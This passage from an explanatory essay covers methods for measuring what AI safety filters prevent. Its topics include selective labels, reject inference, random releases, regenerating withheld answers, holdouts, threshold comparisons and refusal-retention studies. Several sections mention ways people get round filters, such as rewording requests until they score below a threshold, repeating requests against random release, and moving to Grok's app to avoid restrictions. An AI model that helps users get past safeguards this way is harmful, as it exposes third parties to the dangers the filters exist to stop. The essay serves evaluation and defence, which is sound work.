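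While the old filter stays on, the log lacks the model's replies to the requests that filter blocks, so graders can judge those requests but not what the user would have received. The attackers who remain in the traffic have also had months to learn how to get past the old filter. The new filter may look unusually good against them if it was built to fix the weaknesses they exploit, or unusually bad if the same tricks work on both filters.

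## Learning from logged refusals

When a company starts blocking requests with a filter that it had been running silently, it no longer sees what answers the flagged users would have received. A logged refusal is a record of a request that the system declined or blocked. It contains the request and the decision but usually no answer, and it can't show what the user would have done with an answer, so the log is least informative about the cases where the safeguard acted.

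Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. One of their examples is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. A prediction model tested on these outcomes is therefore tested only on people whom judges considered safe enough to release.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem at a company that made very small loans. If the model rejected someone a loan officer had approved, D'Amour could check whether that person had repaid. But D'Amour couldn't check the model's decision to approve someone the officer had rejected, because no loan had been made.

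A company that wants to change its filter faces the same asymmetry. Suppose the current filter blocks 5,000 exchanges a month. If a stricter filter would block another 1,000, graders can read the answers those users received. If a looser filter would let 1,000 of the 5,000 through, the log contains no answers for them, so the number of extra harmful answers could be anything from 0 to 1,000.

Accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can therefore mislead regulators as well as companies. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and to be appropriately accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that the required documentation may leave out the outcomes that matter most.

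Lakkaraju and colleagues got around the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, and the two see similar cases. The researchers can have a predictive model pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was released, so their outcomes are known. A filter that applies one threshold to everybody has no lenient counterpart. However, an AI model's randomness sometimes leads it to refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one, and Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, treats this as an experiment.

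### How lenders guess what rejected applicants would have done

Lenders have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s, because they never see how rejected applicants would have repaid. Rejected applications can far outnumber loans. In 2012, the online lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications, according to data analysed in *Hidden Tails* (2026).

Methods for filling the gap are called reject inference. One method, re-weighting, uses accepted applicants to stand in for rejected ones with similar scores. If a lender accepted 100 people in a score band and rejected 300, each accepted person counts as four. This works only if accepted and rejected people with the same score would repay equally often. It fails if the lender rejected some people for reasons the score doesn't reflect, such as a court judgment over an unpaid debt.

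In another method, extrapolation, analysts train a model on accepted applicants, use it to guess which rejected applicants would have defaulted, and then train a new model on both groups. The guesses contain no new information about repayment, so the new model makes mostly the same predictions as the old one.

Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, could test both methods because they had data from a lender that had temporarily accepted almost everyone and recorded whom it would normally have rejected. A model built on the normally accepted applicants classified 76% of such applicants correctly, but only 71% of all applicants. When the researchers simulated a lender that accepted only the safest fifth, the figures were 89% and 70%, so a stricter lender would have overestimated its model's accuracy by more.

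Re-weighting did no better than ignoring the rejected applicants, and did noticeably worse when the imitated lender rejected most people. Crook and Banasik called extrapolation "both useless and harmless". *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) later reviewed the research and found no study in which re-weighting brought a significant improvement.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a lender in Spain that had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those the lender had accepted in the normal way. The paper tests nine ways of correcting for the missing outcomes, and five ranked below ignoring the rejected applicants. The worst was to assume that every rejected applicant would have defaulted, which is like counting every blocked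 request as a harm prevented.

Their own method ranked best, but they still concluded that reject inference has modest potential to improve a model. They had more success estimating how good an existing model was, by assigning each rejected applicant a probability of default instead of leaving rejected applicants out. The typical error in one common measure of accuracy, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect model, fell from 0.12 to 0.01. The random approvals allowed them to confirm that the estimate was right. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that without such data, every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

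Reject inference would be even harder for a chatbot company. A lender eventually learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but a chatbot company rarely learns what people did with the answers they received, so it has few outcomes to extrapolate from.

### Stripe's random releases

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Michael Manapat of the payments company Stripe described a more direct remedy. Stripe's model gives every card payment a fraud score, and in Manapat's example Stripe blocks payments that score above 50. To find out whether the blocks are right, Stripe lets through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked and waits to see whether the cardholders dispute them, which can take two months.

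Each released payment represents 20 that the model flagged, so it gets a weight of 20. Manapat illustrated this with invented figures for a million payments.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments allowed | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds among those allowed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each allowed payment | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds in total | 10,000 | 80,000 |

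The model's estimated precision is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. Its estimated recall is

80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) = 0.89.

Chance adds little error here, because the 95% interval for the number of flagged frauds runs from about 79,000 to 81,000, and the recall barely changes across that range. The estimate for the silently run fraud filter was far less certain because graders had to search millions of exchanges for the ones it had missed. Stripe doesn't have to search, because cardholders dispute the fraudulent payments they find on their statements.

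The price of this knowledge is the 4,000 frauds that Stripe let through. Manapat suggested thinking of that price as a budget, for example $10,000 a month, and spending it where it buys the most information. A payment that scores 51 could easily be legitimate, while one that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore lets the release probability fall as the score rises, and weights each payment by one divided by its own probability. The estimated number of frauds is

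Σ yᵢ / pᵢ,

where the sum covers all allowed payments, yᵢ is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability that Stripe would allow that payment. This method, inverse-probability weighting, is right on average. A fraud with a release probability of 0.2 adds 5 to the total one time in five and nothing the other four times, for an average of 1.

The same log can test thresholds that Stripe has never used. Manapat's example has four allowed payments.

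| Score | Release probability | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | Fraud |

With a threshold of 50, the flagged payments have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. Recall is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 would keep recall at 83% and increase precision to 100%. Lowering it to 40 would catch all the fraud with a precision of 60%. A real decision would need far more than four payments, but the calculation would be the same.

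The calculation also assumes that the payments are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat therefore recommended releasing or blocking whole checkout sessions rather than single payments.

### When one case counts as 1,000

Low release probabilities save money but make the estimates unstable. A case released at a probability of 0.001 counts as 1,000 cases, so the result can depend on whether one such case happens to be in the data.

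Suppose a model flags 2,000 frauds, all with very high scores, and misses 500, so its true recall is 80%. If the company releases each flagged fraud with probability 0.001, it will release two on average, but the actual number will vary.

| Frauds released | Chance of this happening | Estimated frauds flagged | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 27% | 1,000 | 67% |
| 2 | 27% | 2,000 | 80% |
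| 3 | 18% | 3,000 | 86% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 4,000 or more | 89% or more |

With a release probability of 5%, the estimated recall would usually fall between 76% and 83%, but the company would let through about 100 frauds instead of two. At 1%, the estimate would usually fall between 69% and 85%, and the company would let through about 20 frauds.

Stripe had this problem when it tracked precision and recall over a moving 90-day window. The figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the window. Manapat's example was a payment released at a probability of one in 10,000. A company can limit the jumps by setting a minimum release probability, such as 1%, so that no case has a weight above 100.

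Manapat estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the log, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. This understates the uncertainty if the log happens to contain no high-weight cases, because the samples won't contain any either.

### Retraining on what the old model let through

Missing outcomes also damage the next model. In Manapat's account, Stripe trained a fraud model at the end of 2013 and used it to block payments. A year later, Stripe trained a replacement with the same method, kinds of input and amount of data. The new model did much worse in validation and also did badly in production.

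The drop occurred because the first model had spent a year blocking the frauds it could detect, so those frauds were missing from the data used to train the second. If the first model had blocked nearly every fraud sent through a certain anonymising service, for example, the second would have been trained on mostly legitimate payments from that service and learned to treat it as safe. A common first explanation was that fraudsters had adapted. Manapat accepted that they do, but said that this wasn't the reason for such a large drop.

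The poor validation result alone would have been ambiguous, because the validation data also lacked the easy frauds, which made the test harder. The poor results in production are better evidence that the model itself had got worse. To fix this, Stripe included the randomly released payments in the training data and gave them the same weights as in the evaluation.

Guessing the outcomes of refused cases can hide a model's failures. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) cites work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that when lenders repeatedly retrain a model with reject inference, which guesses whether rejected applicants would have repaid, the model's accuracy can rise while its recall collapses. A company that retrains a chatbot filter only on conversations that the old filter allowed runs the same risk, and it might wrongly blame attackers for the drop in recall.

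### Why the gravest requests can't be released at random

A fraudulent payment costs a limited amount of money, and a payment company can decide in advance how much it is willing to lose. If a chatbot gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, the possible loss has no such limit, nobody can reverse it, and the victims never agreed to take part. Letting the chatbot answer 5% of 1,000 such requests would release 50 answers.

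A much lower probability wouldn't solve the problem. At 0.001, the company would expect to give out one dangerous answer, which would count as 1,000 and make the estimate too unstable to use. The company would also learn less from each release than Stripe does, because no one would report what the person did with the answer the way cardholders report fraudulent charges.

Attackers can also exploit random release by repeating a request. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of release, someone who sends the same request 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. The company could prevent this by deciding once per account, but people can open new accounts.

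Kireyev makes the same objection to experiments on refusal policies, which require a company to answer risky requests on purpose. The objection is much weaker for minor harms. A company that filters out fake product reviews could publish 5% of the reviews its filter blocks. This would let through a few more fake reviews, but the company would learn how often it was blocking honest customers.

If a company never releases a certain kind of request, no weighting can recover the missing outcomes, because there are no released cases to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that this problem is common. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no data on what they would have done if released.

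One proposal is to accept the experts' judgement as the correct answer wherever experts almost always agree. For a filter, this would mean labelling every request for a nerve agent recipe as harmful. That is a sensible way to train the next filter, because it keeps the most obvious cases in the data. But it can't be used to measure the current filter's precision on those requests, because it assumes that the filter was right.

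### Generating the withheld answer

When a filter withholds a language model's answer, the company can still generate that answer without sending it to the user. Lenders and courts have no equivalent. A lender, for example, can't find out how a rejected applicant would have repaid without making the loan.

The evaluator takes a random sample of blocked requests, together with the earlier messages in each conversation, and runs them through the same model with the filter off. During these runs, the model has no connection to outside systems, and few people can see the results. Graders then judge whether each answer would have given usable help with something dangerous.

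Sometimes the response a user would have received without the safeguard already exists. *Safe responses matter* (2026) describes a safeguard that can block a response after the model has generated it, and a company using one like it could save the blocked text. If the model itself refused because of its safety training, the evaluator would need a version of the model without that training, and the result would show the effect of the training rather than of the safeguard.

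In a hypothetical case, the fraud filter from the silent run is now active and blocks 5,000 exchanges in a month. The evaluator generates answers for 400 of them.

| Generated answer | In the sample | Estimated among all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses without the filter | 120 | 1,500 |
| Harmless answer | 200 | 2,500 |
| Help with fraud, but too poor to use | 40 | 500 |
| Usable help with fraud | 40 | 500 |

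The filter withheld usable help about 500 times, with a 95% interval from about 370 to 670. It made no difference to the help available in the 1,500 cases where the model would have refused anyway, and it inconvenienced people with harmless requests about 2,500 times. As in tests before release, it is better to generate several answers for each request. A request that gets usable help in one of four answers then counts as a quarter of a case.

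This method has statistical advantages over random release. Without exposing anyone to the answers, the evaluator can sample as many blocked requests as the graders have time to review, including those with the highest scores, so no case needs a weight of 1,000.

The company can check the method against its earlier silent run, when users still received the replies that the filter flagged. Graders read 400 of those replies and found dangerous help in 60. If newly generated answers to the same 400 requests include only 40 with dangerous help, the closed setting is missing about a third of the dangerous replies that the live system produced. The missing cases might involve tools that the model can't use in the closed setting.

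The figure of 500 is an estimate of how many usable answers were withheld. It does not show how many of those users would have committed fraud or found the same help elsewhere. Even usability can be hard to judge. A grader can recognise a convincing fake letter from a bank, but might have to carry out a chemical procedure to find out whether it works.

For the most serious requests, the generated answers are dangerous because someone could steal or leak them. The company can reduce this risk by having an automated grader score the answers inside the closed system, then deleting the text and keeping only the scores. Experts would still need to check some of the scores. The law may forbid generating some material at all, such as sexual images of children, and then the evaluator can grade only the request.

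### What a refusal log needs to contain

For each payment, Stripe records the identifier, the score, the release probability, the action the model would have taken, and the action Stripe took. A chatbot company needs to record the same information and more.

| Record | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|
| A separate identifier and time for each decision | Links later events to the right refusal |
| Score from each classifier | Allows tests of other thresholds |
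| Threshold in force | Shows how close the case was to the boundary |
| Versions of the safeguard, the model and its standing instructions | Allows the evaluator to recreate the conditions |
| Release probability | Gives the weight for each released case |
| Original decision and action taken | Separates random releases from requests that the filter allowed |
| Request, earlier messages and any withheld reply | Allows graders to judge what the safeguard withheld |
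| Later behaviour | Shows whether the user reworded the request, changed the subject or left |

The company has to store the release probability at the time of the decision. If an evaluator later assumes it was 5% when it was 2%, each released case will get a weight of 20 instead of 50, and the estimate will be 60% too low.

The log should record the same information about allowed requests as about blocked ones, except for the withheld reply. Otherwise, a model could mistake a difference in record-keeping for a difference between people, as it could with data from two lenders. *Hidden Tails* notes that LendingClub recorded the amount that rejected applicants requested, but for accepted applicants it may have recorded a lower amount set by its credit department. *The price of a weak shadow variable* found that a German bank had coded one variable differently in its files of accepted and rejected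 applicants.

Follow-up can also fail if the log is organised around users rather than decisions. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026) tracked the prices of cryptocurrency tokens that a trading program had rejected. The system kept only one record per token, so a new rejection ended the follow-up of the previous one. Partly for this reason, only 49% of 2,997 rejections could be matched to a later observation. A chatbot log with one record per user would similarly lose the first refusal when it recorded a second.

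A complete log is also a serious privacy risk. Refused requests can include questions about overdoses, abuse or crime, and many come from people with innocent reasons for asking. A leak could harm those people, and fear of a leak might discourage others from seeking help. EU data protection law limits how much personal information a company can keep and for how long.

Most of the analysis doesn't require names or long-term storage. The company can replace account names with random codes, restrict who can read the text, and follow later behaviour for a fixed period, such as the rest of the session or a week. It can also store the text separately from the scores and delete it sooner. But an evaluator needs the original request to generate the withheld answer, so the company should draw its sample and grade the answers before it deletes the text. It can then keep the scores, grades and release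 probabilities for later comparisons, provided nobody can link them to a person.

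## Comparing users who met the safeguard with users who did not

Regenerating a blocked answer shows what a filter withheld, but not what the user did next. A person who is refused help with a fake bank letter may give up, reword the request, or write the letter alone. To find out how much difference the refusal made, an evaluator has to compare people who met the safeguard with similar people who didn't. The table lists five ways to do this, from strongest to weakest.

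| Design | Who goes without the safeguard | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | A randomly chosen group | The two groups don't affect each other |
| Staged rollout | People whose turn hasn't come yet | The order is random, and nobody changes their behaviour in advance |
| Threshold comparison | People who scored just below the blocking threshold | People can't steer their scores to one side of it |
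| Before-and-after with a comparison group | People in another country or on another product | Both groups would have followed the same trend |
| Plain before-and-after | The same people at an earlier time | Nothing else changed |

### Random holdouts

In 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that asked users whether they wanted to reconsider when they were about to post a reply that a classifier rated as offensive. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes the six-week test, in which 219,052 such users were randomly assigned either to get the prompt or to a holdout group that never saw it. Users in the prompt group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, against 6.20 in the holdout, which is 6.4% fewer. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompt apparently didn't drive people away.

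The effect would have looked larger from the log alone. Users in the prompt group wrote about 213,000 replies that qualified for the prompt. They revised 22% of these and cancelled 9%, together about 66,000. The comparison with the holdout gives a reduction of only about 44,000 offensive replies, presumably because many of the revised replies were still offensive. Even 44,000 may be too high, because the researchers counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the prompt. If a user swapped one insult for another that the classifier missed, the reply would have been counted as inoffensive.

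Random assignment doesn't ensure a fair comparison if the groups affect each other. If the prompt makes some users more polite, people in the holdout who read their replies may become more polite too, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Fraudsters can distort the result in the other direction. Someone with 10 accounts has a 65% chance of getting at least one of them into a 10% holdout, and may then commit every fraud from that account. The filter will then look better than it is, because some frauds have moved from the protected group to the holdout.

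Users held out from one safeguard also still get every other safeguard that is running. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) makes this criticism of an experiment on Facebook. From early November 2020, Meta applied 63 emergency election measures to all users, including the control group. One re-analysis of a companion study estimates that these measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. The experiment could therefore measure only the effect of cleaning up feeds further.

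Holdouts are feasible on live AI systems. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to groups over 153 days, including one with an AI sales agent and one with no agent. Unlike withholding a sales agent, though, withholding a safeguard could put people in danger.

### TikTok's holdout

In 2021, TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful videos, but it kept 10% of US users, about 15 million people, on the old version. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that, according to a confidential company document from 2023, TikTok did this because it was weighing safety against its ability to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics. In January 2022, TikTok randomly placed a 16-year-old from New York in the group left on the old version. His account showed him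 thousands of videos about sadness, loneliness and suicide, and he died by suicide within a month.

Nobody can know whether he would have lived if the safeguard had been on, but the objection to the experiment doesn't depend on that. TikTok had already judged the new version good enough for 90% of its users, and it was withholding the protection from the rest to learn about engagement rather than harm.

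The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"* reports that the company's own review recommended withholding the fix from under 1% of users for seven days, instead of 10% for up to a year. A former trust and safety team leader at TikTok said the test should also have excluded minors. TikTok says the test was routine and that it has since refined its methods. Carville and Mekelburg's *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features* reports that the company denies such tests make the platform less safe for the users in them.

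A smaller holdout of 1% would still have contained about 1.5 million people, enough to estimate the share who open the app on a given day to within 0.1 percentage points. Rare harms are harder to measure. If a harm affects one user in 100,000 during the test, a group of 1.5 million would have about 15 cases on average, and the number could range from 8 to 23 by chance alone. A holdout that is small and short enough to be acceptable may therefore be too small to measure the most serious harms.

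New York's lawsuit against TikTok also alleges that when some users tried to reset their recommendations with a feature called Algo Refresh, the company gave them a placebo version that did nothing. Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* reports more than 63,000 placements in placebo groups across three experiments in 2023. A placebo can separate the effect of a reset from the effect of believing it happened. But these users had asked for the protection, and the company allegedly let them think they had it. One product manager objected at the time, while another employee defended the technique as common in product testing. TikTok has broadly denied the state's allegations, according to The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment*.

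### When withholding a safeguard is defensible

The best argument for holdouts is that safeguards can fail. Without a comparison, a company may keep a useless filter and its false alarms for years and never look for a better filter. Twitter's experiment also had the equipoise that medical researchers look for, because nobody yet knew whether the prompt helped. Users in the holdout kept the service everyone had before, and the company's privacy, policy, legal and research departments reviewed the plan.

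The best argument against experiments that withhold a safeguard from some users, as with silent runs, is that the people at risk often aren't the people in the experiment. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) raise this objection to experiments on social media in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, because leaving some users unmoderated means leaving up content that may hurt others. They add that malicious users could exploit the gap in moderation.

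Like random release, a holdout is therefore easiest to defend when the benefit is uncertain and the possible harm is small and reversible.

For serious harms, a company can instead test two safeguards against each other, so that everyone has some protection. In the earlier fraud example, testing last year's filter against the new one would estimate the three frauds that the upgrade prevents, but not the seven that the new filter prevents in total. The test would also need more than five times as many people, because a gap of three is harder to distinguish from chance than a gap of seven. It also could not distinguish two useless filters from two that work equally well.

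Comparing filters with each other is still often enough, because a company usually has to decide which filter to run, not whether to have one. Where the harm is minor, the company can also compare them with having no filter. On 20 of the websites in *Selling in the Wild*, 10% of visitors got no agent, 30% got human chat, and the rest were split equally between two AI agents. A test of filters for fake product reviews could similarly leave a small group unprotected and assign a larger group to each filter.

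### Staged rollouts

Companies often switch on a new safeguard for a few users at a time to catch faults. If they choose the order at random, the users still waiting can serve as a holdout, and nobody waits longer than the rollout requires. If a company turns on a filter for another random fifth of its users each week, the evaluator can compare one fifth of users with the other four fifths in the first week. By the fifth week nobody is left to compare with, so the design can't measure long-term effects.

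A company that starts with its smallest market, or its safest customers, has not chosen the order at random. The evaluator must then assume parallel trends, meaning that the early and late groups would have changed in the same way without the filter. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, show what a company gains from a random order. In the simplest case, the estimated effect is

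(gap between the groups after the rollout starts) − β × (gap before it starts).

If the order is random, any value of β gives an estimate that is right on average, because the groups differed beforehand only by chance. The evaluator can therefore choose the value that gives the narrowest interval. If the evaluator assumes only parallel trends, β has to be 1 so that the whole earlier gap is subtracted.

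Roth and Sant'Anna's main example is a course in respectful policing that Chicago police officers took in a random order. The original study found large reductions in complaints and in the use of force, and it influenced debates about policing. The random order protected the comparison from differences between groups, but Roth and Sant'Anna then found a statistical error in the analysis, which had not allowed for the different sizes of the groups trained in different months. With a standard method that avoids the error, complaints fell by an estimated 16%, with a 95% interval from a 33% fall to a 1% rise. With the best value of β, the estimated fall was only 5%, with an interval from a 13% fall to a 4% rise.

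### Just above and just below a threshold

An evaluator can also compare users whose requests scored just above and just below a threshold that a company already applies. If a filter blocks requests that score above 0.80, it blocks a request that scores 0.81 and allows one that scores 0.79, although the two are much alike. The users who send such requests should be much alike too, so if the blocked users behave differently afterwards, the block is the likely reason.

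Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this design, called regression discontinuity, on Facebook. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and it deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned their authors. The researchers had data on 412 million public comments by adults in the United States from June to August 2022. They took each user's first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, gave more weight to comments closer to the threshold, and counted how many of the user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted.

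The score didn't decide every case. Facebook removed some comments below the threshold because users reported them, and other systems exempted some above it. The researchers therefore calculated

effect of deletion = (change in later violations at the threshold) / (change in the probability of deletion at the threshold).

For example, Facebook might delete 20% of comments just below the threshold and 80% of those just above it. If users with comments just above it later committed 0.06 fewer violations on average, the effect of a deletion would be 0.10 fewer violations, which is 0.06 divided by the 0.60 difference in deletion rates.

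For first-time offenders, a deletion reduced violations over the next week by 0.12 per user (95% interval 0.08 to 0.15), about half the average of 0.23 among users just below the threshold. Part of the reason is that users whose comments Facebook deleted also posted about a third less that week. But over four weeks there was no clear drop in posting, and violations were still 0.19 lower. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, a deletion prevented about 0.95 later violations, compared with an average of 1.5 just below the threshold. Other people in the thread also broke the rules less often. Deletions had no clear effect in longer threads, and hiding comments had no clear effect either.

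Precision and recall would miss these benefits, because they measure only whether the classifier judged each comment correctly. But the estimates apply only near the threshold. Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden already, so the estimates mostly compare deleting comments with hiding them, rather than with leaving them visible. Some users may also have learned to disguise their threats instead of stopping, which the outcome could miss because it counts only violations that Facebook acted on.

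Comparing requests just above and just below a chatbot filter's threshold could work, but attackers may reword a request until it gets through. The group just below the threshold would then contain the most persistent attackers, and the comparison would fail. An unusually large number of requests just below the threshold would be a sign of this problem. Using only each person's first request reduces it, because that person has not yet learned anything from a refusal. The most serious requests should score far above the threshold, so this design provides little evidence about them.

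### Before-and-after with a comparison group

If a company switches on a filter for a whole country, it has no unfiltered users there to compare with. The evaluator can instead compare the change in that country with the change in a country without the filter.

| | Incidents in the month before | Incidents in the month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the new filter | 40 | 24 | −40% |
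| Country without it | 30 | 27 | −10% |

Incidents fell by 10% even where there was no filter. If they would have fallen by the same proportion in the first country, it would have had

40 × 27 / 30 = 36

incidents without the filter. It had 24, so the estimated reduction is 12 out of 36, or 33% instead of 40%.

This is a version of difference-in-differences. The usual version assumes that incidents in both countries would have changed by the same number rather than the same proportion. The first country would then have had 37 incidents without the filter, and the reduction would be 35%. Roth and Sant'Anna warn that such choices usually matter when timing isn't random, so the evaluator should choose before seeing the results. Data from earlier months can help by showing whether incidents in the two countries rose and fell by similar proportions.

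The calculation also adds uncertainty, because all four counts vary by chance. The ratio of 24 to 36 is 0.67, and its 95% interval comes from dividing and multiplying it by

exp(1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/24 + 1/30 + 1/27)) = 2.07.

The result is compatible with anything from a 68% reduction to a 38% increase. With ten times as many incidents in every cell, the interval would narrow to a reduction of between 16% and 47%.

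Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues used a related design, comparing trends over a longer period, to study Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Facebook removed some antivaccine content, but overall engagement with such content did not fall. Counting removed posts would have made the policy look successful.

### Plain before-and-after

Without the second country, the evaluator in the example would report a 40% reduction. The error can be much larger when a company introduces a safeguard in response to a crisis, as companies often do.

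Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. It then generated more than 4.4 million by 8 January, according to The New York Times (2026), as users asked it to undress women and children in photographs. A safeguard introduced at the peak of such a surge will seem to work even if interest was about to fade anyway, but it might seem to have made things worse if the period after it is compared with a quiet week in December.

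Measuring the share of images that are harmful, rather than the number, removes some of this problem. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of Grok's images in a sample from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. X announced new restrictions on 14 January. Such a steep fall in two weeks probably reflects a safeguard, but the people who joined the craze may have wanted different pictures from those who used Grok later, so the size of the safeguard's effect is unclear.

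Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that users could get around the restrictions on X by going directly to Grok's own website and app, which still produced such images. This makes the website and app a poor comparison group, because blocked users who move there make the safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose that three of the 27 incidents in the unfiltered country came from fraudsters who had left the filtered one. Without them, incidents there would have fallen from 30 to 24, so the expected number in the filtered country would have been 32 rather than 36. The filter then reduced incidents in the filtered country by eight but moved three of them to the unfiltered one, a net reduction of five instead of 12.

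### Random refusals in existing logs

Kireyev's RAW study relies on randomness in whether a model refuses or answers a request, so no company has to set up the comparison. For example, 10 conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo began with exactly the same request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and answered once.

Kireyev used this randomness to estimate how refusals affect whether people continue a conversation. The study covers 15 models and two public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, in 19 combinations of model and dataset. An AI judge labelled each first reply as a refusal or not, and the outcome was whether the user sent another message. The analysis includes only opening messages that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky, because refusals are concentrated there.

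A simple comparison of users who were refused with users who were answered would be misleading, because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. For one model, Koala-13B, refusals appeared to cut the share of users who continued by 21 percentage points in the simple comparison, but by 3 points after adjustment.

One adjustment is matching. Kireyev represented each opening message as a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings have similar lists. Kireyev then paired each refused message with an answered one that had a similar embedding and risk score. Matching on the risk score alone gave much poorer pairs, such as a request for Python code to destroy the world and a medical exam question about a facial nerve.

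Matching discards conversations that have no close counterpart, so the main estimate uses weighting instead. Machine-learning models predict two things from each opening message: the probability e that the chatbot will refuse, and the probability m that the user will continue if it answers. The estimated effect on refused users is

(1/N) × [Σ (Y − m) over refused conversations − Σ (e / (1 − e)) × (Y − m) over answered conversations],

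where N is the number of refused conversations, and Y is 1 if the user continued and 0 otherwise. The first sum compares what refused users did with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second corrects those predictions by checking them against users who did get an answer, with more weight on requests that the chatbot was likely to refuse.

In one of the refused cartoon conversations, the user left but had a predicted 29% chance of continuing if given an answer, so the conversation adds −0.29 to the total. The user who got an answer also left, despite a predicted 37% chance of continuing. That prediction was too high, and the conversation has a weight of almost exactly 1, so it adds 0.37.

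Both methods can fail if a hidden confounder, something missing from the data, affects both the refusal and the user's next step. A phrase typical of jailbreaks, for example, might make a refusal more likely and also be a sign that the user won't give up easily. Kireyev's test measures how strong such a factor would have to be to overturn the result, but it can't show whether one exists. A value of 3 means the factor would have to make the odds of refusal three times as high for one message in a matched pair as for the other.

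Thirteen of the 19 combinations had enough data for a precise estimate.

| Model | Dataset | Change in share of users who continued, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky messages | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky messages | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
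| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky messages | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky messages | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky messages | −4.9 | −11.5 to 1.8 |
| Koala-13B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −3.1 | −6.4 to 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general traffic | −1.0 | −2.4 to 0.4 |
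| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky messages | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| Llama-13B, without safety training | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 0.3 | −1.2 to 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky messages | 8.2 | −5.9 to 22.2 |

Refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued in seven of the 13 cases, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. Four of those seven also scored above 3 on the test for hidden confounders with at least one kind of matching, which strengthens the evidence for them. Two other cases, Koala-13B and GPT-4o mini on general traffic, scored above 3 but showed no clear effect in the main analysis. The result for Vicuna-13B was no longer significant when a different AI judge labelled the refusals.

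These figures measure how refusals affect whether users stay in a conversation, which doesn't tell us how much harm the refusals prevented. A novelist who leaves in annoyance counts the same as a fraudster who gives up. Leaving also doesn't mean giving up, because a user can paste the same request into a new conversation. In the three largest WildChat datasets, around 80% of the matched pairs came from the same internet address. When Kireyev compared only different users, the drops for the two GPT-4 Turbo models were at least as large, so refusals do seem to make users leave. Some of those users were probably trying again elsewhere.

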